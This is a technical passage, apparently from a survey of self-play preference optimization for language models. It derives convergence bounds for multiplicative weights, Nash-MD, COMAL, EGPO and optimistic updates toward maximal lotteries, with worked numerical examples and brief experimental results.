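To bound the regret of the multiplicative-weights update, apply it T times and take logarithms. No probability can exceed 1, so for every response y

log π_1(y) + η Σ_t P(y ≻ π_t) − Σ_t log Z_t ≤ 0

Z_t is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses from the current policy. The win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average one half, so by Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8. Substituting this and rearranging gives

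Σ_t P(y ≻ π_t) − T/2 ≤ log(1/π_1(y))/η + ηT/8

If the first policy gives all N possible responses the same probability, then log(1/π_1(y)) is ln N. The best step size is η = √(8 ln N / T), and the exploitability of the average policy is at most

√(ln N / (2T))

Wu and colleagues state the same 1/√T rate for SPPO's average policy, assuming that the model can represent each updated policy exactly.

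The bound depends on the number of responses, N, only through its logarithm, but for text even the logarithm is large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens, and ln N is about 1,082. According to this bound, it takes about 216,000 rounds to bring the exploitability down to 0.05, so that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time, and each round updates the probability of every possible response.

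A good starting model lowers the number of rounds needed because the bound for an opponent that always answers y depends on log(1/π_1(y)). Suppose the starting model gives the tokens of a 100-token answer y a geometric mean probability of 0.5. Then log(1/π_1(y)) is 69 instead of 1,082, and about 13,900 rounds are enough. With a geometric mean of 0.9, about 2,100 rounds are enough. For an opponent that mixes several answers, the KL divergence of the opponent's policy from the starting model replaces the logarithm. These smaller figures hold only for opponents whose answers the starting model could plausibly have written, so a very good answer that it would almost never produce could still win more than 55% of the time.

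These numbers are far from those used in practice. Chen and colleagues ran SPPO for three rounds. Exploitability can never exceed one half, so the bound is informative only when it is below that. With three rounds and the best step size, this holds only for answers to which the starting model gave a probability of at least 22%. The proof shows that the procedure moves towards the right target, but it can't explain the improvement in those experiments.

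The bound also assumes that the learner knows the exact win rate of every response. Swamy and colleagues extend their result to a learner that sees only one comparison per round, between two responses drawn from its policy. The learner divides each observed result by the probability of having drawn the response, so that its estimates are correct on average, and it sometimes explores at random. The exploitability still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors. However, this rate comes from Exp3, a standard algorithm for learning from partial feedback, whose regret grows with √(N ln N) instead of √(ln N). The result is therefore useless for 50,000¹⁰⁰ separate responses. A language model can avoid the problem only if learning about one response also teaches it about similar ones.

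Another version updates the probability of each next token separately, given the text so far, which is closer to how a language model works. Swamy and colleagues prove that its average also approaches a maximal lottery, but their bound grows in proportion to the length of the response, while the bound for whole responses grows with the square root of the length. For the 100-token example, the token-level bound requires about 173 million rounds, 800 times as many as the whole-response bound. They also note that, as long as batches grow more slowly than √T, developers can hold the policy fixed while they collect each batch of comparisons, which helps when the raters are people.

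### When one answer beats all the others

The results so far concern only the average policy. The final policy also converges if there is a Condorcet winner c and the step size is small enough.

Let Δ be the smallest margin by which c beats another response, let p be its current probability, and write X(y) for the margin of y against the current policy. Three facts are enough for the proof:

- X(c) is at least (1 − p)Δ, because c ties with itself and beats everything else by at least Δ.
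- X averages zero over responses from the current policy, because the policy ties with itself.
- X² averages at most (1 − p)/2. The other responses have a combined probability of 1 − p and their squared margins are at most ¼, while X(c) is at most (1 − p)/2.

For any number z up to 1, exp(z) is at most 1 + z + z². With margins in place of win rates, the normalising constant is therefore at most 1 + η²(1 − p)/2. If p′ is the probability of c in the next round, this gives

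log(p′/p) ≥ η(1 − p)(Δ − η/2)

The right side is positive whenever η is below 2Δ and p is below 1, so the probability of c rises in every round. The probability cannot level off below 1, because the right side would then stay above a fixed positive number.

The same inequality implies that the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of at least 1 + η(Δ − η/2) per round. This bound is largest at η = Δ. Suppose c beats every other response at least 60% of the time, so that Δ = 0.1, and the starting model gives c one time in a million. With η = 0.1, the policy gives c at least 90% of the time after about 3,200 rounds. No opponent can then win more than 55% of the time, and the odds of getting a response other than c at least halve every 139 rounds after that.

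A small Δ makes convergence slow, since the guaranteed growth per round is Δ²/2. If the second-best response is a paraphrase that loses to c only 50.1% of the time, the guaranteed growth is one part in two million per round. The slow convergence does little harm, because a policy that splits its probability between the two is already almost impossible to exploit. A starting probability of exactly zero is worse, because the update multiplies probabilities and so leaves zero unchanged. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but training can only promote responses that they produce often enough to be compared.

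Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate for the average policy under stricter conditions. The best option must beat every other by more than Δ, and no two of the others may differ by more than Δ. If the policy starts from equal probabilities, its average's exploitability shrinks in proportion to N ln T / (ΔT), so doubling the number of rounds T halves it, apart from the logarithm. They conclude that aiming at a maximal lottery requires few extra rounds when there is a clear best option.

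The second condition is hard to satisfy for text. Suppose the best answer beats the runner-up 55% of the time, and both beat gibberish 99% of the time. The runner-up's margin over gibberish is 0.49, far more than the 0.05 by which it loses to the best answer, so the condition fails. The rate is also proportional to the number of responses N, which makes it unusable when there are many possible texts.

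The argument from the odds also requires c to beat every other response by at least Δ, but it sets no limit on the margins between the others. Once c has most of the probability, the exploitability of the current policy falls by at least a constant factor per round, so its sum over all rounds is finite. The exploitability of the average policy is at most the average of the policies' exploitabilities, so it is at most a constant divided by T. This constant depends on log(1/π_1(c)) instead of N, but it grows with 1/Δ² instead of 1/Δ, so the bound of Swamy and colleagues can be better when there are few responses and the margins are small.

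### Why the policy moves away from the equilibrium of a cycle

In a cycle, the final policy behaves quite differently. Let p* be a maximal lottery that gives every option a positive probability, and measure how far the policy is from it by the divergence

D(p*, π) = Σ_y p*(y) · log(p*(y) / π(y))

This is a KL divergence, averaged over responses from the lottery instead of the policy. Putting the update into this formula gives the change in one round:

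D(p*, π_{t+1}) − D(p*, π_t) = log Z_t − η · P(p* ≻ π_t)

A maximal lottery ties with every option to which it gives positive probability. Here that includes all options, so p* ties with every policy and P(p* ≻ π_t) is ½. Z_t is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses y drawn from the current policy, whose average win rate against itself is ½. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so Z_t is at least exp(η/2) and the divergence never falls.

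Equality holds only if every option has the same win rate against the current policy, in which case that policy is already a maximal lottery. Otherwise the divergence rises in every round, whatever the step size, so the final policy cannot approach p* unless it starts there.

Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.8. The maximal lottery then picks each option with probability 1/3. The run starts with probabilities of 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c, and uses η = 1. The first-round win rates are 0.53 for a, 0.41 for b and 0.56 for c, so the next policy is about (0.514, 0.274, 0.212), and the divergence rises from 0.070 to 0.072. The table continues the run, with each policy and average listed in the order a, b, c.

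| Round | Policy | Divergence | Exploitability of policy | Average so far | Exploitability of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.417, 0.162, 0.421 | 0.088 | 0.077 | 0.493, 0.213, 0.294 | 0.084 |
| 20 | 0.159, 0.319, 0.522 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.374, 0.216, 0.410 | 0.048 |
| 30 | 0.209, 0.598, 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.121 | 0.302, 0.311, 0.386 | 0.025 |
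| 40 | 0.585, 0.286, 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.329, 0.349, 0.323 | 0.008 |

While a is common, c does well because it beats a. Once c is common, b takes over, and then a again. After about 40 rounds the policy has circled the equilibrium once and is further from it than at the start. A developer who stopped at round 30 and kept the final policy would have a model that gives b 60% of the time and loses 62% of its comparisons to a. The average policy over the same 30 rounds loses at most 52.5% of its comparisons to any opponent.

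The average policy does well because the policy circles. Before the probabilities are rescaled, the logarithm of each option's weight grows by η times its win rate in every round. If the policy returns close to where it was, the weights of all the options have grown by nearly the same factor, so all the options had nearly the same average win rate over that circle. They therefore all nearly tie with the average policy, which must be close to the lottery. The average gets worse again during the next circle, but each circle affects it less as the number of rounds grows. The general bound is loose in this example, guaranteeing only that the exploitability is at most 0.165 at round 40.

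A smaller step slows the outward drift but doesn't stop it. The divergence grows each round by an amount roughly proportional to η², and a turn takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/η. With η = 0.1, a turn would take about ten times as many rounds and add about a tenth as much to the divergence. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the policy would keep circling at a constant divergence.

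If the lottery leaves some options out, the divergence can fall at first. While the policy still uses sufficiently bad options, P(p* ≻ π_t) is larger than one half, which can outweigh the effect of Jensen's inequality. As the policy drops those options, the lottery loses this advantage, and the cycle among the remaining options drives the updates.

The average policy is awkward to use because it requires storing the models from every round, or at least a representative sample of them. This is a practical reason to change the update so that the final policy also converges.

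### An urn that stays near the lottery

Researchers in other fields have studied similar processes without machine learning. In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandl and Brandt (2021) describe an urn of balls, each labelled with one option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls, relabels the one with the less preferred option to match the other, and puts both back. With a small probability r, called the mutation rate, someone instead draws one ball and gives it a random label.

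The urn is closely related to the multiplicative-weights update. With N balls and no mutations, the expected change in an option's share is (4/N) times the share times the option's margin against the urn's current mixture. For a small step size η, the update changes an option's probability by about η times that probability times the same margin. An urn of 5,000 balls therefore moves, on average, like self-play with a step size of 0.0008. Each round of the urn uses only one answer from one person, while each round of the update requires the win rate of every option.

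Brandl and Brandt prove a stronger result than convergence of the average. For any tolerance and any fraction of rounds below 100%, if the mutation rate is low enough and the urn has enough balls for that rate, the urn's contents are within the tolerance of a maximal lottery in at least that fraction of rounds in the long run. This holds with probability 1 from any starting mixture, and the chance of falling noticeably short of that fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The winning options announced in each round also approximately follow the lottery.

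Mutations are essential to the proof. Without them, chance eventually removes all labels but one, even in a balanced cycle, and a lost label can never return. Mutations also stop the circling. Brandl and Brandt show that with infinitely many balls, the mixture settles at a single point for any positive mutation rate, and that this point approaches a maximal lottery as the rate goes to zero. At a rate of exactly zero, the mixture ends up circling at a constant divergence. The random labels pull the mixture slightly towards equal shares, which is enough to turn a closed orbit into an inward spiral. Several methods for making a language model's final policy converge use a similar pull towards a fixed distribution.

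The mutation rate also must not be too low for the number of balls. Otherwise, most of the time all the balls in the urn have the same label, which changes only occasionally.

When there is a Condorcet winner, a fairly small urn can work. Brandl and Brandt simulated 900 voters and three options, one of which beats both others by two to one, with 50 balls and a mutation rate of 0.02. From round 177 until the run ended at round 1,000, the winner was on at least 45 balls in all but three rounds. Only 160 voters had answered a question by round 177. For the same voters and a mutation rate of 1/60, their formula gives 70 balls as enough to keep the winner on 90% of the balls in 90% of the rounds. However, an earlier step of the proof requires at least 354 balls at that rate.

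Cycles need much larger urns. For a three-way cycle in which each option beats the next two thirds of the time, Brandl and Brandt ran an urn of 5,000 balls for 500,000 rounds. For an example with four options, three of which have positive probability in the maximal lottery, they ran 50,000 balls for ten million rounds. The general theorem gives no usable formula for how many balls or rounds are needed.

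If the urn starts with equal shares and nobody relabels a ball, each option wins with probability proportional to its Borda score, which is a randomised form of Borda's rule. The maximal lottery emerges only because relabelling changes the opponents along with the winners. If all the voters decide each comparison by majority, the urn approaches the majority-only version of the maximal lottery instead of the version that uses margins.

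### Drawing two balls or three

Laslier and Laslier (2013), in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*, study an urn with a growing number of balls. Each comparison has a fixed winner, so the target is the majority-only lottery. In the simpler process, they draw two balls, compare their labels and add a new ball with the winning label.

This process identifies which options belong in the lottery, but not their probabilities. With probability 1, the share of every option outside the lottery goes to zero. If there is a Condorcet winner, its share therefore goes to 1, as in self-play. If the lottery includes every option and there are at least three, then with probability 1 the shares never converge. They can also fail to converge when the lottery includes several options but not all of them.

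According to Brandl and Brandt, even the running average of the shares fails to converge in this process. Because the urn keeps growing, each new ball changes the shares less, and the effective step size falls in proportion to 1/t. Each cycle around the equilibrium then takes longer than the previous one by a constant factor, so the latest cycle always makes up a large part of the average. Self-play with a step size proportional to 1/t would have the same problem. The step size in the regret bound avoids it by staying constant throughout the run, although its value depends on the planned number of rounds.

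Laslier and Laslier solve this by drawing three balls instead of two. They compare the first two labels, compare the winner with the third, and add a ball with the final winner's label. If one of the three labels beats the other two, it always wins. If the three form a cycle, the order of drawing decides the winner, so each has the same chance. They prove that the shares in the urn then converge to the lottery with probability 1, for any set of options and any starting urn, without mutations or averaging.

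A three-way cycle shows why the third ball helps. Let a, b and c be the shares of the three options and track the sum of their logarithms, which is largest when all three are equal. If the urn is large enough to ignore chance, drawing two balls leaves this sum unchanged, so the shares circle at a constant divergence. Drawing three balls increases it at a rate proportional to

a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca

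This expression is positive unless all three shares are equal, so the shares must approach one third each. When one option is very common, a third draw gives the option that beats it another chance to win, but also makes that option face more opponents before it earns a ball. Together, these effects turn the orbit inwards. Laslier and Laslier prove this only for comparisons with a fixed winner, and a growing urn converges very slowly. Still, their result shows that the update rule, not the preferences, causes the circling, because the same cycle of options has a stable outcome under a slightly different rule.

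## Making the final policy converge

The average policy requires storing every round's model, which soon becomes impractical. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so the 2,100 rounds in the previous section's most favourable example would fill about 34 terabytes. For a small table of options, the average is a single list of probabilities, which is easy to store. But averaging the parameters of language models doesn't average the probabilities of whole responses. Developers could train another model to imitate samples from the mixture, but the imitation would introduce errors. It is simpler to change the update so that the last model is good by itself.

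### Adding a penalty to the game

Munos and colleagues charge each player for its distance from a reference model μ. When the players use policies π and π′, the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ)

The two payoffs still add up to 1. The best reply to a fixed opponent has the same form as the best policy in standard RLHF, with the win rate in place of the reward. At equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself:

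π(y) = μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z

This is the regularised equilibrium, written π_τ below. Horwitz and colleagues identify it with the quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995.

Unlike maximal lotteries, it is always unique. Suppose two policies p and q both satisfy the equation, and let d(y) = p(y) − q(y). Taking logarithms, subtracting one equation from the other and summing with weights d(y) gives

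KL(p, q) + KL(q, p) = (1/τ) · Σ_a Σ_b d(a) · d(b) · P(a ≻ b)

Swapping the names a and b in the double sum replaces P(a ≻ b) with 1 − P(a ≻ b). The 1 contributes nothing because the differences d add up to zero, so the double sum equals its own negative and must be zero. Both divergences are then zero, so p and q are the same policy.

The penalty can stop the circling in the same way as the random relabelling in Brandl and Brandt's urn.

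### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, has two steps per round. It first blends the current policy with the reference model:

ν_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

(The symbol ∝ means that the right side still has to be rescaled to sum to one.) It then applies the basic update to the blend, using win rates against the blend:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ ν_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ ν_t))

They prove that in each round

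KL(π_τ, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_τ, π_t) + 2η²

A short argument shows why. As in the previous section, the second step changes the divergence by log Z − η · P(π_τ ≻ ν_t), and Hoeffding's lemma limits log Z to η/2 + η²/8. No policy beats π_τ in the penalised game, so ½ − P(π_τ ≻ ν_t) is at most τ · KL(ν_t, μ) − τ · KL(π_τ, μ). The second step therefore adds at most

ητ · KL(ν_t, μ) − ητ · KL(π_τ, μ) + η²/8

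The blending step satisfies

KL(π_τ, ν_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_τ, π_t) + ητ · KL(π_τ, μ) − ητ · KL(ν_t, μ)

When we add the two, every term with μ cancels. The cancellation depends on using the blend as the opponent. This leaves the inequality of Munos and colleagues, with η²/8 in place of their 2η².

With a constant step size, this inequality only guarantees that the policy gets within about 2η/τ of the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the step, using η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)) with rounds counted from zero, and obtain

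KL(π_τ, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

The proof is by induction. If the bound holds in round t, the divergence in round t + 1 is at most (8/τ²)[t/((t + 1)(t + 2)) + 1/(t + 2)²]. The sum in brackets is less than 1/(t + 2), so the bound also holds in round t + 1.

This bound does not depend on the number of possible responses or on the smallest probability in the reference model. That matters for text, which has an enormous number of possible responses, some of them extremely improbable under the reference model. Munos and colleagues point out that the guarantee for MTPO, a similar algorithm that plays against the current policy instead of the blend, does depend on the smallest reference probability.

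### How far the penalty moves the target

Suppose a beats b with probability 0.6, and the reference model gives a only 1% of the time. The maximal lottery always gives a. Whatever the opponent does, a's win rate is 0.1 higher than b's, so at the regularised equilibrium the odds of a are

(1/99) · exp(0.1/τ)

At τ = 0.1, the exponential is 2.7, and the equilibrium gives *a* only 2.7% of the time. An opponent who always answers *a* beats it 59.7% of the time. At τ = 0.01, the exponential is about 22,000, and the equilibrium gives *a* 99.6% of the time. The target is much better, but the Nash-MD bound grows a hundredfold, from 800/(T + 1) to 80,000/(T + 1). Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes 80,000 rounds at τ = 0.1 and 8 million at τ = 0.01.

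The bound is very loose here. Because the two win rates always differ by 0.1, a single round of Nash-MD with η = 1/τ reaches the equilibrium exactly. The same happens whenever each win probability is one half plus the difference between two scores, since the best reply is then the same against every opponent. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) extends this to preferences that are close to this additive form. If they are close enough, a policy that jumps to its best reply in every round converges geometrically to the regularised equilibrium, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. Jumping to the best reply can fail when preferences form a cycle. In the previous section's cycle, where each win has a probability of 0.8, it leads away from the equilibrium with a uniform reference model unless τ is above about 0.17.

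The bias also has a general limit. Since no policy beats π_τ in the penalised game, an opponent who always gives the response y wins against it at most

½ + τ · log(1/μ(y))

of the time. For the 100-token answer in the previous section whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of 0.5, the logarithm is 69. Suppose developers want to be sure that this answer wins no more than 55% of the time, and allow half of the 5 points for the bias and half for incomplete convergence. They need τ = 0.00036 and, by the Nash-MD bound, about 49 billion rounds. The average policy of the basic update needed 13,900.

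Some of this bias is welcome. Munos and colleagues motivate the penalty by cases in which the oracle is more accurate on responses like the reference model's, or in which the reference model is known to be safe. But the penalty limits the probability of any response that is rare under the reference model, whether the oracle overrates it or it really is better.

### Moving the reference

The bias comes from a reference model that stays fixed while the policy improves. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call the reference a magnet and periodically replace it with the latest equilibrium. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, use the same scheme:

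1. Find the regularised equilibrium for the current reference model.
2. Make that equilibrium the new reference model.
3. Repeat.

In the example with two options and τ = 0.1, each stage multiplies the odds of a by 2.7. The probability of a is 2.7% after one stage, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. Ten stages at τ = 0.1 therefore reach exactly the same policy as one stage at τ = 0.01, and further stages bring it as close to the maximal lottery as desired.

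To see why this also works in a cycle, write ρ_n for the reference model at stage n. The next one satisfies

ρ_{n+1}(y) ∝ ρ_n(y) · exp(P(y ≻ ρ_{n+1})/τ)

This is the basic update with η = 1/τ, except that the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. The new policy wins half the time against itself, which fixes the normalising constant, and for any maximal lottery p* the change in divergence is then

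KL(p*, ρ_{n+1}) − KL(p*, ρ_n) = −KL(ρ_{n+1}, ρ_n) − (P(p* ≻ ρ_{n+1}) − ½)/τ

Neither term on the right can be positive, since p* wins at least half the time against every opponent. The policy therefore never moves away from the lottery, whereas in a full cycle the basic update moved it away in every round.

The table uses the cycle with win probabilities of 0.8, the same starting point as the previous section, and τ = 0.1. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability of 1/3.

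| Stage | Policy (a, b, c) | Divergence from the lottery | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.410, 0.253, 0.337 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.328, 0.296, 0.376 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.313, 0.335, 0.352 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

With a fixed reference model, the policy would stop at the first stage, where c still beats it 54.7% of the time. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues ran a similar test on three options in a cycle, with win probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Only COMAL reached the maximal lottery. The basic update and SPPO spiralled outwards, and a method with a fixed reference converged to a different policy.

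Their convergence theorem assumes that some maximal lottery gives positive probability to every response the starting policy can produce. This condition fails when there is a strict Condorcet winner c, because the only maximal lottery then always chooses c. The formula for the divergence still shows convergence in that case. If c beats every other response by at least Δ and the current policy gives it probability p, the divergence falls by at least Δ(1 − p)/τ in each stage. The divergence cannot fall below zero, so p must approach 1. Wang and colleagues state their result without this condition and require only that the starting policy gives every response positive probability.

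Neither theorem gives the number of stages needed. Later papers differ on how fast Magnetic Preference Optimization converges. One comparison lists only eventual convergence, and another lists a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ² for a tolerance of δ.

Each stage also contains a training run of its own. For that inner run, COMAL uses the basic update with the penalty added:

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_k))

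Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ/2, provided that η is at most τ/(τ² + ½). Researchers in this field call this geometric convergence a linear rate. Wang and colleagues rely on a similar rate, also with a step size limited by τ. With the largest step COMAL allows, the bound guarantees that the divergence falls by about 1% per round at τ = 0.1 and by about 0.01% at τ = 0.01. At these rates, reducing it a hundredfold takes about 470 rounds at τ = 0.1 and 46,000 at τ = 0.01. Ten such stages with the stronger penalty (τ = 0.1) thus take about 4,700 rounds, a tenth as many as a single stage with the weaker one.

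Updating the reference policy weakens the protection that a fixed reference gives against exploiting errors in the oracle. After ten stages, the policy has drifted as far from the starting model as it would have with a penalty ten times weaker, so it can exploit those errors just as easily. Developers who want some protection can stop after a few stages.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) keeps the penalty for diverging from a fixed reference and adds one for diverging from a recent version of the policy. The second penalty stabilises training, but the method still converges to the regularised equilibrium, so the bias from the fixed reference remains.

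Their reason for adding the second anchor comes from studying policies with shared parameters instead of a separate probability for each response. They first analyse plain self-play by gradient steps. Each step also changes the opponent, so their proof that the final policy converges requires a penalty strong enough to outweigh this effect. The proof also requires batches of comparisons that grow during training, because noise in a step disturbs both the policy and its opponent. The second anchor removes the condition on the penalty. The theory still assumes that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from equilibrium. They verify this assumption for simple softmax policies and a class of well-behaved parameterisations, but a large neural network might not satisfy it.

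### Looking ahead

When an update depends on the new policy it produces, finding that policy takes an inner training run because it isn't known in advance. Guessing the new policy takes less compute. The extragradient method first drafts the next policy with the ordinary update, then returns to the current policy and updates it again using win rates against the draft.

In the cycle with win probabilities of 0.8 and η = 1, the starting policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the draft is (0.514, 0.274, 0.212). Against the draft, the win rates are 51.9% for a, 40.9% for b and 57.2% for c. Updating the starting policy with these win rates gives (0.510, 0.274, 0.215). The divergence from the lottery falls from 0.0702 to 0.0685, whereas the basic update raised it to 0.0720. Closer to the lottery, the divergence falls by about 3% per round, so it halves about every 24 rounds.

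Without a penalty, this is the mirror-prox method that Arkadi Nemirovski published in 2004. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues count it among the methods whose final policy converges, and describe how to implement it for language models. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, add a penalty towards a fixed reference model. Both steps of EGPO start from the same blend:

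- Draft: π′(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))
- Update: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π′))

With exact win rates, they prove that

KL(π_τ, π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T · KL(π_τ, π_0)

In their simulations on small tables, EGPO beat the other methods by the most at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty they tried. With stronger penalties, the single-step update did about as well as EGPO.

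They also obtain a guarantee for the original game by making the penalty weak enough to keep the bias within the tolerance. If there are N responses, the reference model and the first policy are both uniform, and τ = ε/(4 ln N), then the final policy's exploitability is at most ε/2 after a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/(ηε). This does not guarantee convergence to the maximal lottery itself, because with τ fixed, more rounds only bring the policy closer to the regularised equilibrium. A smaller tolerance therefore requires a new run with a weaker penalty. A uniform reference is also a strange choice for text, since it would produce almost nothing but gibberish.

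The number of rounds depends on N through η, which the theorem limits to 1/(τ + 2N + 1). With 1,000 responses and a target exploitability of 0.05, the theorem guarantees a 63% reduction in the final policy's divergence only after about 550,000 rounds. The bound for the average policy of the basic update reaches the same target in far fewer rounds, about 1,400. The limit on η is probably stricter than necessary. For three options and no penalty it would be 1/7, yet the cycle above converges with η = 1.

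When the win rates are estimates, their errors add a term to the bound that doesn't shrink with more rounds. For independent errors with variance parameter σ², it is

4σ² · ln(3N)/τ

If each win rate is the average of B independent comparisons, σ² is at most 1/(4B). Even with three responses and τ = 0.1, keeping this term below 0.01 takes about 2,200 comparisons per response in each of the two steps. At τ = 0.01 it takes ten times as many. The version of EGPO for networks also requires pairs of responses drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Tiapkin and colleagues call this requirement impractical for language models, and Zhou and colleagues approximate it by sampling varied text from the current model.

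### Reusing the last round's win rates

Optimistic multiplicative weights avoids the second set of comparisons. It assumes that each win rate will change by as much in the next round as it did in the last one:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})])

In the same three-way cycle with η = 1, the divergence again falls by about 3% per round near the lottery, using half as many comparisons as the extragradient method.

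In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (December 2025), Chen, Zhou and colleagues proved that this update converges at a linear rate without any penalty. After an initial phase in which the policy may swing back and forth, the final policy's divergence from a maximal lottery shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The theorem requires only that the step size η times the largest margin be less than one half, which is always true when η is below 1. An earlier proof by Wei and colleagues (2020) needed the equilibrium to be unique, and its constants grew exponentially as the smallest probability in the lottery fell, whereas those in the new proof grow only polynomially.

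The theorem's one demanding condition is that some maximal lottery uses every option. It fails if there is a strict Condorcet winner, or if a single response is bad enough to be left out. Even without bad responses, it rarely holds. A lottery that uses every option must tie with all of them, so its probabilities solve N equations. If N is even, these equations usually have only the zero solution. If N is odd, they have a nonzero solution, but its entries must all have the same sign to be probabilities. Reversing all of one option's results flips the sign of that option's entry, so if every such reversal is equally likely, the chance that all the signs agree is 1 in 2^(N−1), or about one in a million with 21 options.

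The previous section showed that the basic update already converges when there is a strict Condorcet winner. Neither that result nor the linear-rate theorem covers preferences whose maximal lottery mixes several responses and excludes others. This is probably the usual case for a language model when there is no Condorcet winner, since most possible texts are nonsense that the lottery would exclude.

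"Linear" also describes only the dependence on the number of rounds. The exponent of the rate contains the cube of the smallest probability in the lottery, which is at most 1/N, so with 1,000 options the cube is at most one billionth. The bound on the initial phase contains N² divided by the sixth power of the same probability, so it can grow like N⁸. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that for a broad class of algorithms that includes this one, the final policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even in games with two actions.

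### Small gains in training runs

Experiments on language models show some benefit from these changes, though the tests are small. Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment varied the weight that Nash-MD opponents put on the reference model. The model trained with a weight of one eighth beat the plain self-play model 59.2% of the time, but the one trained with a weight of three quarters won only 31.0%. At the higher weight, the policy learned too little because its opponent was so close to the reference model.

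Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, for up to 42 rounds, with seven passes over the same instructions. With a fixed reference and a weak penalty for departing from it, progress stalled after the second pass. COMAL continued from that point with a new reference and improved until the sixth pass. Its best model won 55.9% of comparisons with the best model trained without the penalty, but only 51.3% with the best one trained with the fixed reference and weak penalty. If the test used all 805 AlpacaEval instructions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the second result is compatible with no difference. The same preference model supplied the verdicts in both training and testing.

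Zhou and colleagues trained Google's small Gemma-2-2B model, using a fine-tuned copy of the same model as both oracle and judge. EGPO won about 77% of comparisons with the starting model, against 73% for Nash-MD and 70% to 72% for Magnetic Preference Optimization. In direct comparisons, EGPO won 53% to 56% against Nash-MD and 51% to 53% against Magnetic Preference Optimization. The pairwise majorities contain no cycle and fit a single ranking, with EGPO first and the starting model last. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the preferences as non-transitive, because Magnetic Preference Optimization beat Nash-MD directly despite doing worse against the starting model.

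### Comparing the guarantees

The table assumes exact win rates unless it says otherwise. N is the number of possible responses.

| Method | What converges | To which equilibrium | Rate | Further assumptions | Extra cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic update | Average policy | Maximal lottery | Exploitability at most √(ln N / (2T)) | Uniform first policy | Storing each round's model |
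| Nash-MD | Final policy | Regularised | KL at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | None | Opponent blended with the reference |
| Basic update with penalty | Final policy | Regularised | KL falls by a factor of 1 − ητ/2 per round | η at most τ/(τ² + ½) | Reference model's probabilities |
| Proximal-point Nash learning | Final policy | Regularised | Convergence with high probability from sampled comparisons | Well-behaved parameters | A second anchor |
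| Magnetic Preference Optimization, COMAL | Reference after each stage | Maximal lottery | No rate in their theorems | Each stage solved; COMAL also needs a lottery that uses every response | A full inner run per stage |
| EGPO, fixed τ | Final policy | Regularised | KL falls by a factor of 1 − ητ per round | η at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1) | A second set of comparisons |
| EGPO, τ = ε/(4 ln N) | Final policy | Exploitability at most ε/2 in the original game | About 1/(ηε) rounds | Same limit on η; uniform reference | A second set of comparisons |
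| Mirror prox | Final policy | Maximal lottery | No rate given for preference games | Small enough steps | A second set of comparisons |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Final policy | Maximal lottery | Linear after an initial phase | Some lottery uses every option | Keeping the last win rates |

For the game without a penalty, EGPO has the strongest guarantee among those compared here that hold for all preferences and state a number of rounds. Optimistic multiplicative weights converges faster and reaches the lottery itself, but only if some maximal lottery gives every option some probability. Other approaches may do better, such as the general reduction in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), which turns average-iterate convergence into last-iterate convergence.

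All the unpenalised guarantees in the table require exact win rates, which no one has for a language model. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) uses only the sampled results of play and gives a convergence rate of about T^(−1/4) for the final policy, where T is the number of rounds. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds.

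## Running self-play on a language model

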